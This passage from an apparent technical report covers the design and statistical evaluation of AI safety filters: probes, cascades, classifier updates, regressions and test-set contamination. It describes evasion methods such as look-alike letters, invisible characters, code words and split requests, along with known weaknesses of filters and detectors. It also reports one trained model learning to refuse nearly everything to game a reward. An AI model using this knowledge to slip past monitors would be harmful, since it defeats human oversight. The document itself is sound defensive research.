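| As collected | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Canonicalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Canonicalising the test text helped both detectors, but canonicalising the training data did harm. RAID's training data contains many copies of the same articles with different disguises. For three of those disguises, canonicalisation restores the original text exactly, which turns the disguised copies into duplicates that the usual deduplication removes. This removed 35.4% of the rows in one sample. A detector trained on the remaining rows had no examples of those disguises to learn from. When tested on disguised text that had not been canonicalised, it caught only 11% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters.

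The detector trained on the data as collected caught 86% and 74% of the same texts. Canonicalising the test text raised both figures to 97%, the same as for undisguised text. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 11% and 1% to 97%, but these figures appear to come from two differently trained detectors, so a fair comparison starts from 86% and 74%.

Within each row of the table, both figures come from the same trained detector, so only the canonicalisation of the test text differs. The rows are harder to compare because they come from separate training runs, and the detector trained with canonicalised data also had fewer training examples. When Mady and colleagues repeated one training run with three random seeds, the catch rate varied by 10.7 points, so the two-point difference between the rows in the last column could be chance. The 14-point difference in the other column is more convincing,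 especially as a second pair of detectors, with some extra features, differed by 18 points in the same direction.

Almost all of the benefit came from handling look-alike letters and invisible characters. Canonicalisation did not help with paraphrased text. It made no measurable difference on two other collections, which contain no disguised characters, so it seems to do little damage to ordinary English. Mady and colleagues did not test other languages, where the damage would probably be greater.

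These disguises probably affect a safety filter in the same way as a detector of AI-written text, even though the two have different jobs, because they break familiar words into fragments that a language model has rarely seen. The same two disguises also hurt Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that divides text into tokens differently and has no specially trained classifier. The practical advice for a safety filter is to keep disguised examples in the training data and canonicalise only what the finished filter reads, as Baszta already does.

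### Reading the prompt and response together

Canonicalisation does not help when an attacker disguises the meaning instead of the characters, for example with code words or by scattering a request through a long document. Such disguises also make the model less accurate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

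The exchange classifier first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates the exchange again after each new batch of response tokens. It stores its computations on the earlier text, so it only has to process the new tokens. A harmful request split into pieces across the prompt may look harmless at first and become recognisable once the model starts combining the pieces in its response.

Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in this system at less than half the rate they did in the earlier pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of training data for both systems and set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. But the old response classifier was smaller than its replacement, so the improvement may come partly from size. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, which the researchers believe made little difference. A cleaner test would have compared two classifiers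 of equal size, one given only the response and the other given the response with its prompt.

### The cost of a cascade

If the first stage of a cascade passes a share p of the traffic to the second, and the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, then

average cost per exchange = c₁ + p · c₂

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. In units of the second stage's compute per exchange (c₂), the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, so the researchers needed a first stage that used less compute. A probe uses almost none, and theirs passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the average to about 0.055, or one eighth of the previous figure.

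| System | Main changes from the row above | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | A larger model reads the response, together with the prompt | 150 |
| First cascade | Small first stage, newer models, more efficient software | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | The probe replaces the first stage and also contributes to the final score | 3.5 |

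The last step is the easiest to attribute, because both cascades use a second stage built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the formula predicts the eightfold saving in the table almost exactly. Cunningham and colleagues also report a hundredfold saving compared with running the Haiku classifier on everything, but that figure comes from an analysis of recorded exchanges. The probe passed on 5.5% of real traffic, and at that rate the saving would be about eighteenfold.

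Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the system it published in 2025 added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model it guarded. These percentages depend on the guarded model as well as the filter, because the same filter would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute.

### A probe that judges while the model writes

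A probe uses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all layers into one long list a(t), multiply it by learned weights w and add a constant b:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

The result z(t) is a logit, a score that the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

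The simplest probe would raise too many false alarms, because one odd token can get a high score and a single score above the threshold stops the response. During training, the researchers therefore smooth the logits by averaging them over the last M tokens, with M = 16:

m(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score doesn't trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which is easier because it stores only one number.

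Training needs another adjustment because each example has just one label for the whole exchange, y = 1 for harmful or y = 0 for harmless. A harmful exchange usually starts with harmless text. If training penalised errors equally at every token, it would push the probe to treat that harmless opening as suspicious. The researchers instead give each token a weight v(t) that grows with its score:

v(t) = exp(m(t)/τ) / Σₛ exp(m(s)/τ)

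loss = Σₜ v(t) · ℓ(y, σ(m(t)))

Here ℓ is the standard penalty for a predicted probability p, equal to −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The constant τ controls how strongly this softmax-weighted loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

If an exchange has three smoothed logits, −3, −3 and 2, the last one receives about 99% of the weight. The table compares the loss with what equal weights would give.

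| True label | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, a low score on the opening followed by a high score is the desired result, but equal weights would still produce a large loss. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would have stopped a legitimate answer, and the softmax-weighted loss is almost three times the equally weighted loss.

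To measure the effect of these choices, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without each one and tested them on the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges described earlier. They again set every probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Attacks succeeded most often against probes with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting, less often against probes with one of the two, and least often against probes with both. Smoothing windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The full probe did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5.

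These comparisons are good evidence that smoothing and weighting help, at least on attacks like those in the collection. They are weaker evidence of how well the probe would work against someone trying to defeat it. Anthropic plausibly argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, but the attacks in this test were recordings and could not adapt to the probe.

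The test also counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer, so the true attack success rates may be higher. Although the probe and the external classifiers refused the same share of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Some of its success at stopping attacks about chemistry and biology may therefore come from flagging scientific content more readily, whether or not it is harmful.

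### Combining the probe with a classifier

When the probe passes on an exchange, the Haiku classifier reads the text and the system adds the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe has a weight of 0.55 and gives 3, and the classifier has a weight of 0.45 and gives −1, the final logit is 1.2. The probe's influence on the decision also depends on how much its logits vary, so it is greater than 55% if they vary more widely than the classifier's.

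Like the either-filter rule, averaging helps most when the two components make different mistakes. Suppose each logit is the correct score plus a random error, and that the errors have the same variance V and a correlation of ρ. With equal weights, the error in the average has a variance of

V · (1 + ρ) / 2

With ρ = 1, both components always make the same error and the average is no better than either alone. With ρ = 0, averaging halves the variance. For example, suppose the errors are normally distributed and the correct score for certain attacks is two standard deviations above the threshold. Each component alone misses 2.3% of these attacks. Their average misses 2.0% if ρ = 0.9, 1.0% if ρ = 0.5 and 0.2% if ρ = 0.

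This would explain why adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced attack success more than adding a second text classifier did. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between the components' scores, not between their errors. Two accurate classifiers will give similar scores because both recognise the most harmful exchanges. The lower correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it. The direct evidence is the lower attack success, though, as noted earlier, the researchers chose the weights using the test data.

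### Training the model to suit the filter

A developer can also leave the filter as it is and change the answers it judges. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) do this with Boundary Guidance, which trains the model to keep its answers' scores away from the filter's threshold. They point out that training a model to avoid being blocked can produce answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable.

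Suppose a higher filter score means a higher chance of harm. Then as an answer's score rises, blocking it becomes more worthwhile and showing it becomes less so. At a well-chosen threshold, the two options are equally good. The system picks the better option on either side, so the value of its decision is lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it.

In the experiments, t runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. During training, an answer y to a prompt x earns the reward

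R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

where u is a separate model's rating of the answer's quality. Ball and Haupt trained four open models on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreaks, plainly harmful questions and ordinary requests. Meta's Llama Guard 2 served as the filter both during training and in the test. GPT-4.1 then rated what the user would see, with harmfulness from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4. A blocked answer got the lowest rating on both scales.

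| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and the one drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The filter and its threshold stayed the same, so the improvement came from training the models. It is less clear whether avoiding the threshold caused it, because Ball and Haupt compared their models with the untrained originals but not with models trained in the usual way to avoid being blocked. Almost any extra safety training might have made the answers less harmful.

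When the reward omitted the quality rating, leaving only |t − 0.5|, the three larger models still became less harmful and kept their helpfulness. The smallest learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. Refusing is an easy way to get a score far from the threshold. Two smaller filters caused a similar problem for Qwen2.5 7B. With ShieldGemma 2B, for example, the model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

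Another variant rewarded the model for giving more blatantly harmful answers to harmful prompts, on the theory that these would be easier for the filter to block. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models. For the largest, it rose from 0.14 to 0.27, even though the number of blocked answers increased from 33 to 305. The filter still missed some of the harmful answers that the model had learned to give. The main reward has a milder form of this risk, because the term |t − 0.5| is just as high for an obviously harmful answer as for an obviously safe one.

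The gains in helpfulness also depend on the rater. When Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash repeat the ratings for the models trained without the quality term, it rated the three smaller models as less helpful and only the largest as more helpful. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

If the filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, this training could lead the model to produce more of it, since those answers also score far from the threshold. Boundary Guidance also ties the model to one filter. An answer that Llama Guard 2 scores as clearly safe may be close to its successor's threshold, and Ball and Haupt leave open how well a trained model works after its developer changes the filter. Until someone tests that, a developer who uses the method should probably test the model and filter together after each filter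 update.

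## Comparing the new version with the old

Once a developer has changed a filter, the change can be tested by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. The test has four steps:

1. Score a set of harmless requests with both versions, and set each version's threshold so that it flags the same share of them.
2. Run both versions on a second set of harmless requests to check that their false-positive rates still match.
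3. Run both versions on attacks that played no part in building either of them, and record which version catches each attack.
4. Count the attacks that only one version catches.

The examples with 1,000 attacks in this section are invented. The figures for them are the text's own arithmetic, from the formulas shown.

### Matching the false-positive rates

Each version needs its own threshold, because the same score can mean different things in different versions. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the model the probe reads with an updated one. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate.

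*NormDetect* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-written text at the same number of false positives. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents. When the other detector's threshold was set so that it also flagged 21, the two caught 60.3% and 61.2% of the AI-written texts, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. *NormDetect* treats this comparison only as a diagnostic, because the threshold was chosen using the same documents that measured the false positives. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector, also warns that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes the results look too good.

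The harmless requests used to set the threshold can determine which version performs better. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes with the model's own refusals at a matched false-positive rate. The probes did better when the threshold was set only on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but at that threshold a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4%. When the threshold was set on the jailbreak-style prompts instead, the refusals outperformed the probes. A developer should therefore use harmless requests that resemble the filter's real traffic, especially because a threshold that flags 1% of one chat collection can flag 2.0% to 3.6% of another (*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, 2026).

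The harmless set also has to be large. If a developer sets a threshold so that 5 of 10,000 harmless requests score above it, the observed rate is 0.05%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.12%. With 50 of 100,000, the range narrows to 0.04% to 0.07%. (Both are 95% ranges calculated for this report, assuming independent requests.) Two versions that match on the smaller set could therefore flag harmless requests at rates that differ severalfold in service.

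*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) covers an extreme case, in which filters for robot instructions had thresholds based on only 71 harmless examples. Each threshold depended on the one or two highest-scoring examples, so the paper resampled the harmless set as well as the attacks to calculate confidence intervals. Anyone comparing two filters can do the same by drawing a new harmless set at random from the old one, resetting both thresholds, and repeating this thousands of times.

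### Gains, losses and McNemar's test

Suppose the old version catches 800 of 1,000 attacks and the new one catches 830 at the same false-positive rate. Very different changes can produce this net gain of 30.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions catch | 780 | 700 |
| Only the new version catches (gained) | 50 | 130 |
| Only the old version catches (lost) | 20 | 100 |
| Neither version catches | 150 | 70 |
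| Net gain | 30 | 30 |
| McNemar's z | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.0003 | 0.048 |
| 95% interval for the net gain | 14 to 46 | 0 to 60 |

McNemar's test uses only the attacks on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each of these attacks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With g gains and l losses,

z = (g − l) / √(g + l)

For change A this is 30/√70 ≈ 3.6, and for change B it is 30/√230 ≈ 2.0. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, between two equally good versions. The difference for change A would be very hard to explain by chance. The p-value for change B is just under the usual 5% limit, but a common correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between gains and losses, raises it to 0.056. Change B is therefore borderline evidence of improvement at best.

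The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the corrected formula for 25 or more disagreements and calculates the exact coin-toss probability for fewer.

If the developer compared only the totals, 800 and 830, as though each version had faced different attacks, z would be 1.7 for both changes. The developer would then miss the strong evidence for change A. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a tutorial, also recommends McNemar's test over a comparison of two proportions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing gives a more precise answer without additional questions when the same questions are hard for both models, as is usually the case.

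The number of attacks a test needs also depends on how often the versions disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, Miller's formula works out at roughly

n = 7.85 × (share gained + share lost) / (share gained − share lost)²

To detect a net gain of three percentage points by testing both versions on the same attacks, a developer needs about 600 attacks if the versions disagree as often as in change A, and about 2,000 if they disagree as often as in change B. Testing each version on a separate set requires about 2,600 attacks per set.

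Developers usually test more than one candidate, which makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares four pairs of models on the same 546 cases. In one pair, the first model did better on 17 cases and the second on 6, giving a p-value of 0.035. Holm's correction, which raises p-values to account for the number of comparisons, increased this to 0.104, which was no longer significant. A developer who tries ten versions of a filter should correct for all ten, including the nine that were discarded. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every pair, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once.

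### Regressions

The lost attacks are regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Change B has 100 of them and change A only 20, even though the net gain is the same. An attacker who already knows one of those 100 has a working attack on the day of the update, and the 130 new catches don't prevent that.

Research on other classifiers suggests that regressions are normal. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call regressions in image classifiers negative flips. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights were both right on 78.3% of the images, yet they gave different answers on 10.4%. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced a text classifier for recognising duplicate questions with a larger one. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points,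 but 2.82% of the test cases went from right to wrong, so about 3.2% must have gone from wrong to right. On the four tasks in their main table, changing only the random seed made 2.3% to 4.2% of cases go from right to wrong.

Small overall improvements need particularly careful checking because they may come with more new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024), on updates to language models, reports more negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, when the overall gain is smaller. In the tasks studied in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), as many as three in ten of a new model's errors were negative flips.

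Published regression rates use two denominators. Yan and Xie's groups divide the number of regressions by the total number of test cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right. For change B, the first method gives 10% and the second gives 12.5%.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a way to predict which cases would regress, using signals such as the model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs. The most useful signal varied with the task and the update, so a developer can't rely on a score to pick out the important regressions and has to read them all. Reading 20 or even 100 lost attacks takes a person a few hours.

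When the new version lets through a supposed attack that the old one blocked, the reader should first check whether the prompt is really an attack. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. If the label is wrong, the new version may have been right to let the prompt through. The reader should then check the score, because one just below the threshold could be due to chance in training, and another random seed might reverse the result, whereas a very low score means the new version detects nothing suspicious. Finally, the reader should look for a language, topic or other feature that the missed attacks share. Twenty missed attacks in Portuguese are more worrying than twenty unrelated near misses, because they suggest that the new version has lost most of its ability to detect attacks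 in that language.

Some verdicts also change from run to run. A classifier with fixed weights should give the same text the same score every time, but a filter that writes out its reasoning may not, and neither will a test that includes the guarded model's response. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested two versions of Llama on 2,000 exam questions, asking each version every question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points overall, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably declined on 10.3%. Comparing one answer per question from each version missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find were not reliable. When verdicts vary, a developer should run each attack several times before concluding that the filter has regressed on it.

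A test on recorded attacks can miss another type of regression, in which the new filter still catches the recorded attack but lets through a slightly altered copy that the old filter would have caught. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which an updated model no longer resists deliberate alterations of an input that the old model resisted.

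Yan and colleagues reduced regressions by training the new model with a penalty for differing from the old one's outputs, weighted more heavily on examples the old model had got right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of test images, while the new model's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. For a filter, the simplest protection is still to run the old version alongside the new one, although this produces the extra false positives described earlier.

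### Variants of one template

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 attacks as independent. In practice, developers often make attacks by putting different requests into a few templates. If a filter recognises a template, it will probably catch most of the variants, so the fiftieth variant adds much less information than the first. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for n attacks in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group:

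effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose a test set has 20 templates with 50 variants each, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The number of attacks must then be divided by 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. If the filter catches 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 12.5 percentage points either way, instead of the 2.5 points for 1,000 independent attacks.

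A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and developers should estimate the real value from their own results. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how language models name people, measured a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 answers to each prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

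These corrections apply to the catch rate of one version. A comparison of two versions on the same attacks should instead use the correlation between the changes, where a gain counts as +1, a loss as −1 and no change as 0. If both versions catch every variant of one template and miss every variant of another, each version's results are highly correlated within templates, but no result changes between versions. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparing models on shared prompts, where the ordinary correction can be wrong in direction as well as size.

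Suppose all 50 gains in change A come from a single template, and the 20 losses are split evenly between two others. McNemar's test still gives z ≈ 3.6, but Miller's formula for paired and grouped results gives about 0.6. The new version improved on one template and got worse on two, so these results are not evidence of a general improvement.

A bootstrap can also account for this if it draws whole templates at random instead of individual attacks. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) warns that resampling the variants separately makes confidence intervals too narrow. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark, resamples its 43 template families as groups and recalculates its main results with each family left out in turn. In the example above, leaving out the one improved template turns a net gain of 30 into a net loss of 20.

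Scores from related harmless requests give less information about a threshold than the same number of independent scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) estimates that about 25,000 scores from some 500 questions are as informative as roughly 800 to 1,300 independent ones. Adding independent templates or conversations therefore usually helps more than adding variants of existing ones.

### How many harmless requests

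A filter that flags none of 3,000 harmless requests could still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Kaur gives a figure of 2,995 requests for the same bound. In general, if a filter flags none of n harmless requests, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/n. The limit rises quickly if there are any false positives.

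| False positives in 3,000 harmless requests | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

Even a filter with a true rate of 0.05% would flag at least one of the 3,000 requests 78% of the time, so a developer who needs to show a rate below 0.1% should plan for a larger set.

Comparing two low rates takes far more data. For false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, the number of requests needed per version in an unpaired test is approximately

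n = 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.10% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 47,000 requests per version. This is consistent with Kaur's calculation of 4,670 per version for 0.5% and 1%, since rates ten times lower require about ten times as many requests.

Running both versions on the same requests can reduce the number needed. About 16,000 requests are enough if the new version flags everything the old one does and more, as happens when a developer adds a second filter and blocks whatever either filter flags. If the two versions never flag the same request, the test still needs about 47,000, although both versions can use the same ones.

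Many published test sets are much smaller. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its filter flagged 1 of 238 harmless requests, while two others flagged 14 and 85. The set is large enough to show that the new filter flags fewer of these requests than the others. But its observed rate of 0.42% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.3%. That range is too wide for a useful estimate of how many people the filter would wrongly block in a service with a million exchanges a day.

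### Removing one component at a time

If the new version contains several changes, a before-and-after test measures only their combined effect. An ablation measures each component's contribution by removing one component at a time from the complete new system and testing what remains. The developer puts each component back before removing the next. With three components, the developer tests four systems on the same inputs, the complete one and three that each lack one component.

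The developer has to reset the threshold after removing each component. Suppose a complete system catches 92% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.10%. Without its probe, it catches 80%, but its false-positive rate also falls to 0.05%. If lowering the remaining filter's threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 0.10% and raises the catch rate to 85%, the probe contributes 7 percentage points rather than 12.

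Ablation can also make useful components look useless if they do the same job. If canonicalisation and a new classifier would each catch the same 100 disguised attacks, removing either one alone loses none of them. A developer might therefore delete both components, and the filter would then miss all 100. Adding each component separately to the old system would reveal the overlap. Testing every combination would show fully how the components interact, but three components would then require eight systems instead of four.

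If a component affects training, the developer has to retrain the system without it, and training results vary by chance. Each version needs several runs, because one run of each cannot establish a gain of two or three points given the variation that Mady and colleagues found between random seeds.

Tehabsim and colleagues included a control when they updated MTK, one of the existing detectors they evaluated. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with examples from one family of attacks, which add a suffix to the request. In the control test, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On Llama 3, the detector caught 0.2% of the suffix attacks before the change, 0.2% after the control replacement and 100% after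 the targeted one. The improvement therefore came from what the new references contained.

### Results for each attack family

The same experiment shows why an average over all attacks is not enough. The average catch rate over all twelve attack families rose from 72% to 75%, but only because the rate on suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%. The average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral as the underlying model, the same change reduced the catch rate on suffix attacks from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

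An overall catch rate also depends on how many attacks from each family the developer happened to collect. Suppose a new version catches 90% of family A and 50% of family B, while the old one catches 70% of each. On a test set with 800 attacks from A and 200 from B, the new version catches 82% overall and the old one catches 70%. With the proportions reversed, the new version catches 58% and the old one still catches 70%. Neither overall rate predicts how well the new version will do in use, where attackers can choose the family that works.

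Breaking results down by family makes chance findings more likely. If nothing has changed in any of twelve families, separate tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant difference, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's correction controls this error rate, but detecting a real change in a family then takes more attacks. One of the families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, which uses persuasive paraphrases, had only 19 prompts. The detector caught 14 of them on Llama 2, or 74%, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 91%. A developer should therefore report the number of attacks newly caught and newly missed in each family as well as the percentages, and collect more attacks for any family whose result would affect the decision to deploy.

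## How a filter comes to fit its test corpus

All these comparisons assume that the test inputs are new to the filter. If they are not, the filter can overfit its test corpus, meaning it scores better there than it would on new inputs of the same kind. This can happen without anyone intending it. The training data may contain test prompts or close copies of them, or the filter may learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. The developer can also cause it by choosing among versions by their test scores, or by writing rules after reading the attacks the filter missed.

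### Test prompts in the training data

PIGuard is a small open detector of prompt injections. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs and tested it on two benchmarks. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which hides them in the replies of an agent's tools. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. An earlier comparison of nine open guardrails, which Liu cites, relied on BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects hidden injections effectively.

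Liu searched the training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each clean document, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. This search finds only word-for-word copies, so the true overlap may be larger. The test used only attacks from the half that BIPIA reserves for testing, but the emails and tables that surround those attacks could still be in the training data.

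Training on an attack doesn't always help a filter detect it, though. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, as short standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in a simulated shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the database replies that contained an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. With so few in the second group, this is a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that training on the text in another form helped PIGuard. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs laid out like its training data. A search for copied text can therefore miss similarities in layout that affect the results, and some of the overlap it finds may make no difference.

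A search also needs the training data, and Liu could audit only two of fifteen detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) similarly objects that the published scores of two off-the-shelf detectors come from private test sets that outsiders cannot check and that are not fixed against later changes.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin, whose comparison of a probe with Meta's filters appeared earlier, designed his study mainly to test the methods people use to evaluate such classifiers. Overall, 47% of his prompts are malicious, but six of the 18 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe that learns to recognise the Enron collection of business emails can therefore label all of it harmless without learning anything about attacks.

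The usual test, cross-validation, would not reveal this. It splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the probe on all the datasets but one and scores it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 rounds. The table shows the probe's AUROC on four models.

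| Model that the probe reads | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The cross-validation scores are nearly identical, so they also don't show which models give the better probes. Official test sets are no more reliable if they come from the same source as the training data. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on six of them combined. Its false-positive rate on Enron emails was 0.8% when it had been trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not, although Fomin measured the two rates on different samples.

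Some of the gap in AUROC may come from how the pooled figure is calculated. Each round trains a new probe, and the pooled figure compares scores from all 17. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each ranks its own dataset well. Consistent with this, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. But the calculation cannot explain the whole gap, because the ranking within a single dataset was sometimes poor too, with an AUROC of 0.655 on BIPIA alone.

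Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The classifier's input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The result shows that these features contain information about a prompt's source, but not that the safety probe uses it.

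Fomin's retention measure addresses that second question. Let w(j) be the weight that the safety classifier gives to feature j after training on everything, and w(j, −i) its weight after training without dataset i. Then

retention r(j) = the smallest value of w(j, −i) / w(j) over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. When the classifier is retrained with one dataset left out, the weight usually stays near 1.9, but leaving out one particular dataset reduces it to 0.06. The feature's retention is then 0.06/2.0 = 3%, so almost all its weight depended on that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

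A feature with low retention may still be useful on new attacks. For example, a feature that detects attempts to extract a password will lose weight if Mosscap, the only large password dataset, is removed from the training data, even though the feature detects a real attack. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts on Llama. Removing all 14 shortcuts also changed AUROC by only about 0.1 points, because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

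He tried seven standard remedies, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The changes below appear to be measured in accuracy on the left-out datasets, so they are only roughly comparable with the AUROC gaps.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
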